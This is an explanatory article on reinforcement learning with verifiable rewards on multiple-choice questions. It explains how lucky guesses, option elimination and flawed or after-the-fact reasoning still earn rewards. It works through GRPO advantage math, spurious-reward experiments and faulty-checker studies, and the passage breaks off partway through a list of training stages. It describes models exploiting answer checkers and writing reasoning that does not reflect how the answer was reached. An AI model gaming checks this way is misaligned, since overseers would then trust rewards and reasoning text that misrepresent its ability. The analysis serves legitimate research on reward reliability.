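# Lucky guesses in reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions

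## How answer-checked training works and why multiple choice is used for it

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model answers a question several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the responses with right answers more probable. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, but also for multiple-choice exam questions, where the program only has to compare two letters. The program does not check the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, so a model that picks the right letter for a bad reason, or for no reason, earns the full reward.

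In one question from MedQA, a collection of medical board exam questions, a 65-year-old man with hypertension and asthma comes to an emergency department 30 minutes after the onset of acute chest pain. The test-taker must choose which drug to give him in addition to aspirin: nifedipine, enoxaparin, clopidogrel, spironolactone or propranolol. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on such questions and, in *Med-RLVR*, print one of its responses to this one. The model wrote that the man had acute coronary syndrome and an ejection fraction of 58%, that this suggested antiplatelet therapy, and that clopidogrel is a common antiplatelet drug. It correctly answered C. But the ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out at each beat, and a value of 58% is normal. It is no reason to give a drug against clotting, although the coronary syndrome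 is. Zhang and colleagues use the response to illustrate a stage of training and don't comment on the medicine. Under their rule, it earns a reward of 1, the same as if its explanation had been faultless.

### From a response to an update

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name RLVR. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network called the reward model scores each response by predicting what people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function.

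Each training question has text $q$ and options $O = \{o_1, \dots, o_n\}$, of which $o^*$ is correct. The model $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, answers the question $G$ times. Each response is a rollout $y_i = (c_i, a_i)$, made up of reasoning text $c_i$ and a final answer $a_i$, and the $G$ rollouts for one question form a group. The rollouts in a group differ because sampling involves chance. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the common algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization), used 64 rollouts per question. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the report on a recent NVIDIA model, uses 16.

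A short program then extracts the answer from each rollout and compares it with the answer key:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = o^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This formula does not include the reasoning $c_i$. Implementations differ slightly. For instance, Zhang and colleagues first check that the response has the required layout and give −1 if it does not.

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy question every rollout may earn it. GRPO therefore compares each rollout with the others in its group and computes an advantage:

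$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a worked example from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 1 and 0 get the advantages 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all the rewards in a group are equal, none differs from the average, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

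Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected to the division by $\sigma$. The standard deviation is small when nearly all rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives such questions extra weight. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out:

$$A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = r_i - \bar r$$

If only one rollout in a group of 16 is right, it gets an advantage of 3.87 under GRPO and 0.94 under Dr. GRPO. If eight are right, each of them gets 1 under GRPO and 0.5 under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by rollout length, which made the penalty per token (a word or piece of a word) smaller for long wrong responses than for short ones.

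The last step changes the weights. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write the update in a simplified form:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q, O)$$

$J$ is the expected reward, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q, O)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make rollout $y_i$ more probable. The update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The original GRPO also limits how far a single update can go and penalises drift from a reference model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* removes the penalty and makes only one update per batch of fresh rollouts, so its update is close to the formula above. The model then produces new rollouts and the process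 repeats.

One detail of *DeepSeekMath* matters a good deal for what follows. When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. Had GRPO produced the chest-pain response, in a group where some other rollouts were wrong, the update would have raised the probability of the remark about the ejection fraction together with that of the letter C. (Zhang and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO, which estimates its baseline with a separate network. Their reward is equally blind to the argument.)

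### What multiple-choice questions offer a trainer

A multiple-choice question has a stem, which is the question itself, and a list of options. One option is correct, as recorded in the answer key, and the others are called distractors. In another MedQA question, the stem describes a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has had burning on urination for a day, with no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. The question is which treatment is best. The options are ampicillin, ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin, doxycycline, nitrofurantoin and "none of the above", and the key is E, nitrofurantoin.

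Professions with entrance exams have produced multiple-choice questions for decades. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) drew on 192,000 of them from the training portions of two medical collections, on the grounds that they are numerous and typically objective and accurate. For law, *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) assembles questions from the American multistate bar exam, each with an invented legal scenario, a question about it and four choices. *LEXam* (2025) draws on 340 law exams and pairs one right answer with 3, 7, 15 or 31 wrong ones. Both legal datasets are benchmarks, though some of the bar exam material is also in the training portion of MMLU, an older and widely used test.

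Developers no longer depend on old exams for science questions. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an earlier NVIDIA report, describes 135,000 difficult multiple-choice tasks whose questions and answers NVIDIA generated from reference documents. This is the largest RLVR dataset in the report; the larger of its two mathematics sets has 104,000 tasks. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) keeps science questions among its 21 training environments, and in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* multiple choice makes up about 55% of one training stage. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), by researchers outside NVIDIA, also trains on NVIDIA's blend, and multiple choice is the largest group in its test set, with 160 of 512 tasks.

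Multiple-choice answers also take little computation to check. In that study, an answer only has to match a supplied pattern. Without options, the model may write "nitrofurantoin", a brand name or a sentence that includes a dose, and the checker must decide whether these mean the same thing. *Nemotron 3 Nano* therefore uses a language model to judge answers to the free-form version of its science questions, and *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* uses GPT-4o as its judge. A judge model takes more computation than pattern matching and makes mistakes.

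Answer options also help make the correct answer unique. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physical reasoning, excluded multiple-choice questions to reduce correct guesses, but one of its remaining questions had two defensible answers. The question, about metal fatigue, required a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it was marked wrong. A list of options containing only one of the two results would have made clear which was intended.

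The answer key can still be wrong. In the same study, 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on training for advanced science and mathematics, also found wrong keys in its data and warns that they can significantly degrade training. To check the keys, a strong model solved each question, and a key was accepted if the model's answer matched it. About 80% of the data passed at the first attempt. The rest got four more attempts and then sixteen, and one match was enough. That last stage would be weak protection for multiple choice, because a model guessing blindly sixteen times on a four-option question has about a 99% chance of picking any given letter at least once, whether or not that letter is correct.

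Developers disagree about whether the convenience of multiple-choice questions is worth the risk of lucky guesses. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 discarded multiple-choice questions or turned them into free-form ones, while the AlphaMed project trained on medical multiple-choice questions unchanged. Guo and colleagues want to keep the options because, they argue, wrong options written by experts draw out a model's misconceptions so that training can penalise them.

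### Four ways to be right without sound reasoning

A false positive is a rollout that is rewarded even though its reasoning is flawed or absent. Guo and colleagues use the term "spurious rewards". On multiple-choice questions, false positives arise in at least four ways, which have different remedies.

The simplest way to reach the correct answer without knowing it is by chance. Suppose a model does not know which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy. It writes some general remarks on urinary infections that would fit any drug on the list, then picks E, nitrofurantoin, which is correct. In the next rollout it may well pick A. The correct pick was a lucky guess, and with six options a blind guess succeeds one time in six.

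Option exploitation does better than chance. If a question asks which number satisfies x³ − 2x = 21 and the options are 1, 2, 3 and 4, a model can try each number and find that 3 works, without knowing how to solve a cubic equation. On a question about treating a pregnant patient, a model that remembers only that doctors avoid ciprofloxacin and doxycycline in pregnancy can rule out both and guess among the remaining options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports an experiment in which models saw the options without the question. Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, still scored 13 percentage points above random guessing.

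Researchers disagree about whether a correct answer reached by elimination is a false positive. Ruling out impossible options is valid logic, and *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) expressly exempts the elimination of explicit answer choices from what it calls "solution hacking". Guo and colleagues count elimination among the shortcuts that make the reward unreliable. Their view seems better for training when the aim is a model that can answer the question without the options, because skill at comparing options is no use when none are listed, as when a doctor must choose a treatment for a patient.

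A flawed argument can also lead to the right option. Unlike in a guess, the written reasoning supports the letter chosen, but some or all of it is wrong. The remark about the ejection fraction is a mild case. Earlier in training, the same model answered the chest-pain question by recommending aspirin, clopidogrel and beta-blockers, then dismissed propranolol, the only beta-blocker on the list, as "not the best choice". It never mentioned the man's asthma, which is the good reason to reject propranolol, but it also chose C, the right option. Wen and colleagues attribute such coincidences to pretraining, which makes a model good at producing probable answers even when the steps before them are incorrect or incomplete. A short list of options makes these coincidences more likely, because a faulty argument can lead to only a few answers.

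Finally, the model may give its answer first and justify it afterwards, or not at all. For a 35-year-old man with itchy, watery eyes, Zhang and colleagues' model filled its reasoning section with one sentence, stating that ketotifen eye drops were the most appropriate treatment, and answered B. In other rollouts, it gave the correct letter first and then explained the choice. This kind of false positive does not prove ignorance, since the model may well have known the answer without working it out. But an explanation written after the choice cannot have guided it, and a reader cannot always tell whether the model recalled the answer or guessed it, because both can produce the same text.

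### Why this matters for oversight

People who train a model take a rising reward as a sign that it is getting better at medicine or law, and people deciding whether to use it read its benchmark score the same way. If part of the reward came from guesses and tricks with the options, both groups may be crediting the model with an ability it lacks. A multiple-choice benchmark is unlikely to expose the error, because it compares answer letters as the training did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice is a synthetic setting that does not fully represent practical medical tasks such as writing reports or holding a conversation.

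The gap between correct answers and valid solutions can be large, even for the strongest models and on problems much harder to guess. Ren and colleagues searched solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems for cases where a guess, a numerical search or a similar shortcut replaced the step the problem was meant to test. Depending on the model, these solutions made up between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct. The share was 2.2% on common problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. Removing the shortcut solutions can change which model scores higher. GPT-5.5 beat Kimi-K3 by 48.1% to 46.9% on final answers, but Kimi-K3 led by 41.7% to 38.0% after the removal.

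These figures come from an automatic detector, which agreed with human experts on about 75% of solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the detector missed almost two fifths of the cases that the experts found. But judging by their numbers, the experts had passed about a third of the solutions it flagged. The rates are better read as rough estimates, and a lead of under four points as tentative.

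A second worry is about the reasoning text, which supervisors read to find out why a model gave an answer. If good and bad arguments get the same reward, supervisors have little assurance that the text is worth reading. Wen and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that answer-only rewards still favour sound reasoning on average, provided that it leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. On a question with four or five options, the size of that advantage depends on how often unsound reasoning reaches the right answer by luck.

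## How much of the reward is luck, and what a training update does with it

Guo and colleagues split the probability of a reward into two terms, one for sound reasoning and one for unsound reasoning that ends on the right option anyway. In the shorter notation of Wen and colleagues, the probability is

$$P(r=1) = p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta$$

where $p$ is the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ is the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ is the same probability for unsound reasoning. The second term is the rate of false positives. Without options $\beta$ is usually small, but with four of them blind guessing alone brings it to 25%.

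### How many rewards are lucky guesses

Suppose that sound reasoning always gives the right answer ($\alpha = 1$) and that the model otherwise picks one of $n$ options blindly ($\beta = 1/n$). Take a model that reasons soundly in 20% of its rollouts. In 100 rollouts on four-option questions, it earns 20 rewards by reasoning. In the other 80 rollouts it guesses, and it hits the right option 20 times. Half of its rewards are lucky guesses. In general,

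$$\text{lucky share} = \frac{(1-p)/n}{p + (1-p)/n}$$

The share grows as the options get fewer and the model gets weaker:

| Options | Lucky share at 5% sound reasoning | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 83% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 66% | 29% | 9% |

The reward is least reliable on hard questions. This is a problem for training, because a model has little left to learn from questions it already answers reliably.

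Real models rarely guess blindly. Guo and colleagues model $\beta$ as a mixture:

$$\beta = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of unsound rollouts that guess at random, and $s$ is how often the rest pick the right option, for instance because the distractors are implausible. Adding options shrinks only the guessing term, $\lambda/n$. If 20% of rollouts reason soundly, half of the unsound ones guess blindly, and the other half pick the right option 60% of the time, false positives make up 63% of the rewards with four options and 58% with ten, provided $s$ stays the same. Strong distractors lower $s$ instead. When a wrong option matches a common misconception, unsound rollouts choose it more often, which can push $\beta$ below $1/n$.

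### A group of guesses still produces an update

A group in which all rollouts are wrong produces no update, and some training methods discard such groups outright. One of them is DAPO, a variant of GRPO, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), whose *Checking the Checkers* surveys 58 studies of faulty reward checkers. One might hope that this also clears out the questions that the model cannot solve. On free-form questions it mostly does, but eight blind guesses on a four-option question contain at least one right answer with probability

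$$1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90$$

and all eight are right about once in 65,000 groups. Nine in ten hopeless questions therefore pass the filter. Larger groups make it worse, since with 16 rollouts 99% pass. Ten options help, but 57% of groups of eight would still pass. A trainer who wants to know whether a question is solvable has to find out in some other way.

The groups that pass can have a strong effect. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts are right, the GRPO formula reduces to

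$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

If only one of eight answers is right, it gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. Each right answer gets 1.0 if four are right and 0.38 if seven are.

The rarest successes therefore get the most weight, and they are also the most likely to be luck. In a set of four-option questions, for example, half might be too hard for the model, so it guesses. On the other half, it might reason soundly in half of its rollouts and guess in the rest. Of the groups of eight rollouts with one right answer, 98% would then come from the questions that are too hard, compared with 29% of the groups with four right answers. Dr. GRPO reduces this effect but does not remove it.

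Dividing by the standard deviation also gives the advantages in every mixed group the same spread, with an average square of 1. A mixed group of eight blind guesses therefore changes the weights about as much as a group in which only the sound arguments were rewarded.

### When luck is noise and when it is bias

How harmful these pushes are depends on whether they cancel out. The probability of a rollout is the probability of its reasoning text multiplied by the probability of its answer given that text, so the direction of the update has two parts:

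$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c_i) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid c_i)$$

(The question and options are left out for brevity.) GRPO multiplies both parts by the same advantage. If the model guesses blindly, its answer does not depend on what it wrote before. The advantage is then independent of the reasoning text, and the expected update to that text is

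$$\mathbb{E}\left[A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c_i)\right] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c_i)\right] = 0$$

because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. On the question about the pregnant patient, training raises the probability of the general remarks when E happens to follow them and lowers it when A does.

Pure luck is therefore noise as far as the reasoning is concerned, and it does not train the model to prefer vague remarks. But a real training run uses each question only a few times, so the random pushes do not cancel exactly. The weights drift a little at random, and a trainer needs more data to get the same improvement.

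The answer part of the update does not cancel, because right letters always get a positive advantage and wrong letters a negative one. Each update on a question therefore makes the right letter more probable after whatever text the model wrote. If training repeats the same questions, the model can memorise parts of the answer key, which raises its reward without improving its reasoning. The derivation also ignores that the same weights produce both the text and the letter. A change that favours the letter may also alter the text in a direction the formula does not predict.

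However, training can reinforce a flawed route to the answer when that route works better than chance. In a large group under Dr. GRPO, a route's average advantage is its success rate minus the average success rate of all rollouts on that question, so training reinforces any route whose success rate is above that average.

Suppose that on a four-option question 5% of rollouts reason soundly and are always right, 25% rule out two distractors and guess between the other two options, and 70% guess blindly. The overall success rate is 35%, so the average advantage is +0.65 for sound reasoning, +0.15 for elimination and −0.10 for blind guessing. Sound reasoning has by far the largest average advantage, but elimination is five times as common, so training reinforces elimination slightly more in total (25% × 0.15 against 5% × 0.65). Once the overall success rate passes 50%, elimination is below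 average and training starts to suppress it. But if the model never finds a sound argument for the question, the success rate cannot pass 50%, and elimination keeps growing at the expense of guessing.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested more extreme versions of such a bias on simple arithmetic tasks, using deliberately faulty checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that when one checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a faultless checker. Another checker accepted wrong responses that opened with "Certainly", and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a checker accepted wrong responses containing its trigger word only half of the time, the model did not learn to use that word. Random errors mostly delayed learning. A checker's overall error rate did not reliably predict which outcome would occur.

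These triggers are artificial, and a word that is rewarded every time gives a model a stronger incentive than a guess between two options does. But some multiple-choice questions come close. If all the distractors are implausible, elimination leaves only one option, so it works as reliably as a proper argument and earns the same reward.

### Does the reward favour sound reasoning on average?

Wen and colleagues argue that it does, and prove a theorem to that effect under two premises. The first, which they call logical coherence, is that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does ($\alpha > \beta$). The second is that the group is large enough for the average and standard deviation of its rewards to be stable, and that those rewards are not all equal.

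The proof is short. In a large group the average reward approaches $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. Subtracting $\mu$ from $\alpha$ and from $\beta$, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, gives the expected advantages:

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{unsound}] = \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

The first is positive and the second negative whenever $\alpha > \beta$, so on average the updates make sound reasoning more common. The gap $\alpha - \beta$ sets the strength of the signal. For a model that reasons soundly in 20% of its rollouts, always answers correctly when it does, and otherwise guesses blindly, the formulas give:

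| Options | Gap $\alpha-\beta$ | Expected advantage, sound | Expected advantage, unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.22 | −0.31 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.60 | −0.40 |
| None (no lucky answers) | 1.00 | 2.00 | −0.50 |

With four options, the model therefore gets about 60% of the signal it would get if guessing never worked, and with two options it gets about 40%.

The literature on faulty checkers calls the same gap Youden's $J$, the rate at which a checker accepts good responses minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If the trainer wants sound reasoning, a right answer reached by flawed steps counts as a bad response that was accepted, and $J$ equals $\alpha - \beta$. Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical analysis in which the model learns at a speed proportional to $J$ when $J$ is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. Experiments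 on code generation agreed with those directions, and wrongly accepting responses lowered the final score more than wrongly rejecting them. At $J = 0.3$, the score was 14.6 when most errors were acceptances and 16.0 when most were rejections, compared with 20.8 for a clean checker. On multiple-choice questions, luck produces only wrong acceptances, the more harmful kind of error in those experiments.

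Multiple-choice questions weaken both premises of the theorem. Elimination and weak distractors raise $\beta$, and a wrong answer key lowers $\alpha$. When the key names the wrong option, a sound argument gets no reward but a blind guess is still rewarded one time in $n$, so $\alpha$ is below $\beta$ and the update makes sound reasoning less likely. Small groups undermine the second premise. When 5% of rollouts are sound, two-thirds of groups of eight contain no sound rollout. On four-option questions, 64% of the groups with any right answer then contain only lucky ones, so guesses receive all the positive advantage in those groups. When 20% of rollouts are sound, that share falls to 15%.

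The theorem also treats all unsound reasoning as one class with one average success rate. It implies that unsound reasoning as a whole will become less common, but particular unsound habits can still become more common. In the elimination example above, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.32, so the first premise easily holds, yet training reinforces elimination. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training may strengthen wrong ideas that happen to yield right answers.

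### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

To see whether sound reasoning does become more common, Wen and colleagues changed the measure of success. The usual one, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of $K$ sampled rollouts has the right answer. Earlier studies had found that models trained with RLVR beat their base models when $K$ was small but lost the lead when it was large, which suggested that training had added no new ability. Wen and colleagues replied that with enough attempts a base model can hit many answers by luck. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, also requires the chain of thought, meaning the written reasoning, to be correct. If $D$ of $G$ rollouts have both a right answer and sound reasoning,

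$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \bigg/ \binom{G}{K}$$

Pass@K has the same form, with the number of right answers in place of $D$.

The objection to Pass@K applies even to problems that look hard to guess. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, but 1,024 blind guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. On a four-option question, eight blind guesses have a 90% chance of including it.

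The experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, with a version of it trained with RLVR on mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers combined the verdicts under three voting rules. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up in Pass@K as $K$ grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead in CoT-Pass@K up to $K = 1024$. The 2025 results are stronger evidence because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The benefit was less apparent on two easier mathematics sets, and there was none on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

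Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked it step by step. Process accuracy, the share of right answers with sound reasoning, rose from the first steps and kept rising. But after 180 steps, nearly all rollouts on the easier questions had the right answer, while a substantial fraction of them still contained flawed reasoning. The reward could then do little to correct that reasoning, because a group in which every rollout is right produces no update.

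These results support the theorem for the questions used in training, which were mathematics problems with whole-number answers. $\beta$ is low for such problems because a faulty calculation rarely produces the right integer. With four options, the theorem predicts the same direction but a weaker signal, and more unsound reasoning can remain when answer accuracy reaches its ceiling. The results also depend on the judge model, which Wen and colleagues call powerful but not infallible. They checked its verdicts by hand only on some of the hardest problems.

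### What happens when all of the reward is luck

In the extreme case where the reward is a coin toss, it is independent of both the reasoning and the answer. The formulas then give zero for both $J$ and the expected update, so performance should fluctuate without improving.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this experiment and got a different result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and replaced the correctness reward with several substitutes. Before training it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The gains were:

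| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, improved little or got worse under the coin-toss and wrong-label rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models, right-answer rewards clearly worked better even for Qwen, whose score changed by between −0.4 and +4.5 points under the other rewards.

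Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its responses. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Under the coin-toss reward, the share with code rose to about 95%. Forcing each response to begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered accuracy in the Llama and OLMo models.

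Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits, and Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argue that over many random updates, this asymmetry favours whatever the model already tends to do. When they disabled clipping in three different ways, the gains were no longer reliable, although some unclipped runs still did well by chance.

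Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their runs, the model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. They also found gains outside the Qwen-Math models. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of coin-toss training without clipping, before the run broke down around step 150.

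Their own explanation is that a random reward does less damage to a strong model, because it is usually right. The mathematics behind this is less convincing than the experiments. With $n_c$ right rollouts in a group of $G$, they calculate the expected loss of useful advantage as $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, which is exactly what a perfect checker would have provided. A random reward is therefore expected to lose all the useful advantage, whether the model is weak or strong, and the loss is the same for 4 right rollouts out of 16 as for 12. The formula can explain why training fluctuates less when nearly all rollouts are right, but not why accuracy goes up.

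A less impressive explanation is that the Qwen model's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen's rate fell to zero on a benchmark released after the model. The researchers then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only rewarding right answers gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

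The starting scores may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations of the same base models. In most of the papers, the reported score before training was well below what the model gets with suitable prompts and settings, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the properly tested original. Wu and colleagues similarly observed that the standard chat format lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial score, and that much of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to that format.

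Contamination and low baselines probably explain much of the Qwen gains, but not every gain from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* used newly generated arithmetic problems and OLMo-2, whose developers publish snapshots from different stages of training. One experiment trained two snapshots on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. The first came from the end of general pre-training and the second from slightly later, after a more focused stage had begun. The later snapshot gained more in every comparison. In its best run on the earlier snapshot's rollouts, its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80%.

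The average gain over the 16 runs was 4.5 points, but nearly all of it came from that best run. The other 15 gained less than half a point on average. On the later snapshot's own rollouts, the average gain was 13.7 points and depended much less on a single run. The results resemble a random walk in which some models already have a useful skill that they can easily be moved to use. Random updates sometimes make a model use that skill, although the reward contains no information about which answers are right.

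A higher benchmark score after multiple-choice training does not prove that rewarding the correct letters caused the improvement. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a random-reward run as a control. It also states that large gains on Qwen models can occur without any real improvement in capability.

### Errors that repeat

Training can tolerate many reward errors when they are random and vary each time, like coin tosses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But contamination may have inflated both scores, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30% of the questions. In another study, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered scores by 3.0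 to 4.7 points.

Many real checkers make the same mistake every time. A programming task may come with three tests, and a faulty program that passes them once will always pass them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of such errors. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short Python tasks, using as the reward either the original tests or a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, and each version ran five times for 400 steps. Zhang registered the main hypothesis in advance, along with the largest acceptable loss, 1.5 percentage points.

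The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained on them was only 0.20 points worse on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75. A trainer who watched the reward would therefore have overestimated the model's progress. The loss was larger, at 1.6 points, on the evaluation tasks most prone to false positives. Zhang found this in a post hoc analysis, and it depends heavily on five tasks.

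Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives, the programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and judged about 48% of them to be truly wrong. In most of the remaining cases, the stricter tests, or the way they were run, were at fault. For this model and two others, every rewarded program was a false positive in 12% to 14% of the groups that received any reward under the weak tests. That is close to the 15% calculated above for four-option questions at 20% sound reasoning, and far below the 64% at 5%.

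The share of false positives among the rewarded programs stayed about the same during training, at 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. It also did not grow when training was extended to 800 steps. The untrained models had already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected existing errors and that the model did not learn to exploit the tests. One possible explanation is that a right and a wrong program in the same group get the same reward when both pass. Their advantages are then equal, so the update does not favor either one.

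A check before training largely predicted which tasks would produce the most false positives. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded how many of those that passed the original tests failed the other tests. The task rankings by this measure and by false positives during training had a correlation of 0.80.

How far this carries over to multiple choice depends on the kind of false positive. Lucky guesses should harm the reasoning no more than the bugs in Zhang's study, because no particular text is tied to success. Option exploitation is more worrying. The bugs varied so much that all 55 programs in the largest cluster of confirmed errors were different, and a bug that slips past three tests on one task doesn't help on the next. Elimination works on any question with weak distractors, so the same habit can earn rewards across thousands of questions. Zhang's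 null result came from small models and 250 programming tasks, so it gives little reassurance that such a habit is harmless.

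## What training runs on multiple-choice questions have shown

Researchers encountered lucky answers before the term RLVR existed. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a 6-billion-parameter model on its own explanations. The model wrote an explanation and an answer for each question. The researchers kept the explanations that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated the cycle. One task was CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. Random guesses are right 20% of the time, and simple heuristics such as similarity of meaning reach about 30%.

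STaR raised accuracy from 36.6% to 68.8%, and crowdworkers were 30% more likely to prefer the trained model's rationales to the earlier ones on questions that both versions had answered correctly. But some right answers came with no argument. The model would write that the answer must have a certain property, assert that one option had it, and choose that option. Zelikman and colleagues list this kind of problem among the method's limitations. Tasks with high chance performance, such as binary decisions, yield many poor rationales, and they left open how to filter them out. They also found that sampling with more randomness led to more right answers from wrong reasoning. STaR could keep the randomness low, but GRPO can't do so to the same extent because it learns only from groups whose rollouts differ.

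### Six stages in a medical run

Med-RLVR, the study that produced the chest-pain response, gives the most detailed account of how a model's behaviour changes during training on multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, on 10,178 MedQA questions, rewarding correct answer letters and penalising responses that broke the required format. On MedQA, the trained model did about as well as one trained by supervised fine-tuning, which means learning to imitate given answers. On medical questions from outside MedQA, it did about 8 points better. The training therefore taught the model something it could use on unfamiliar questions, but the gain could include some skill at handling options, because those questions were also multiple-choice.

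Zhang and colleagues divide the run into six stages:

1. The model reasons about the question but ignores the required layout.
2. It begins to follow the layout, in long-winded text.
3. It follows the layout fully and reasons more concisely.
4. It gives the answer away at the start of its reasoning section.
5. It puts step-by-step reasoning in front of the section meant for it, and its responses get longer.
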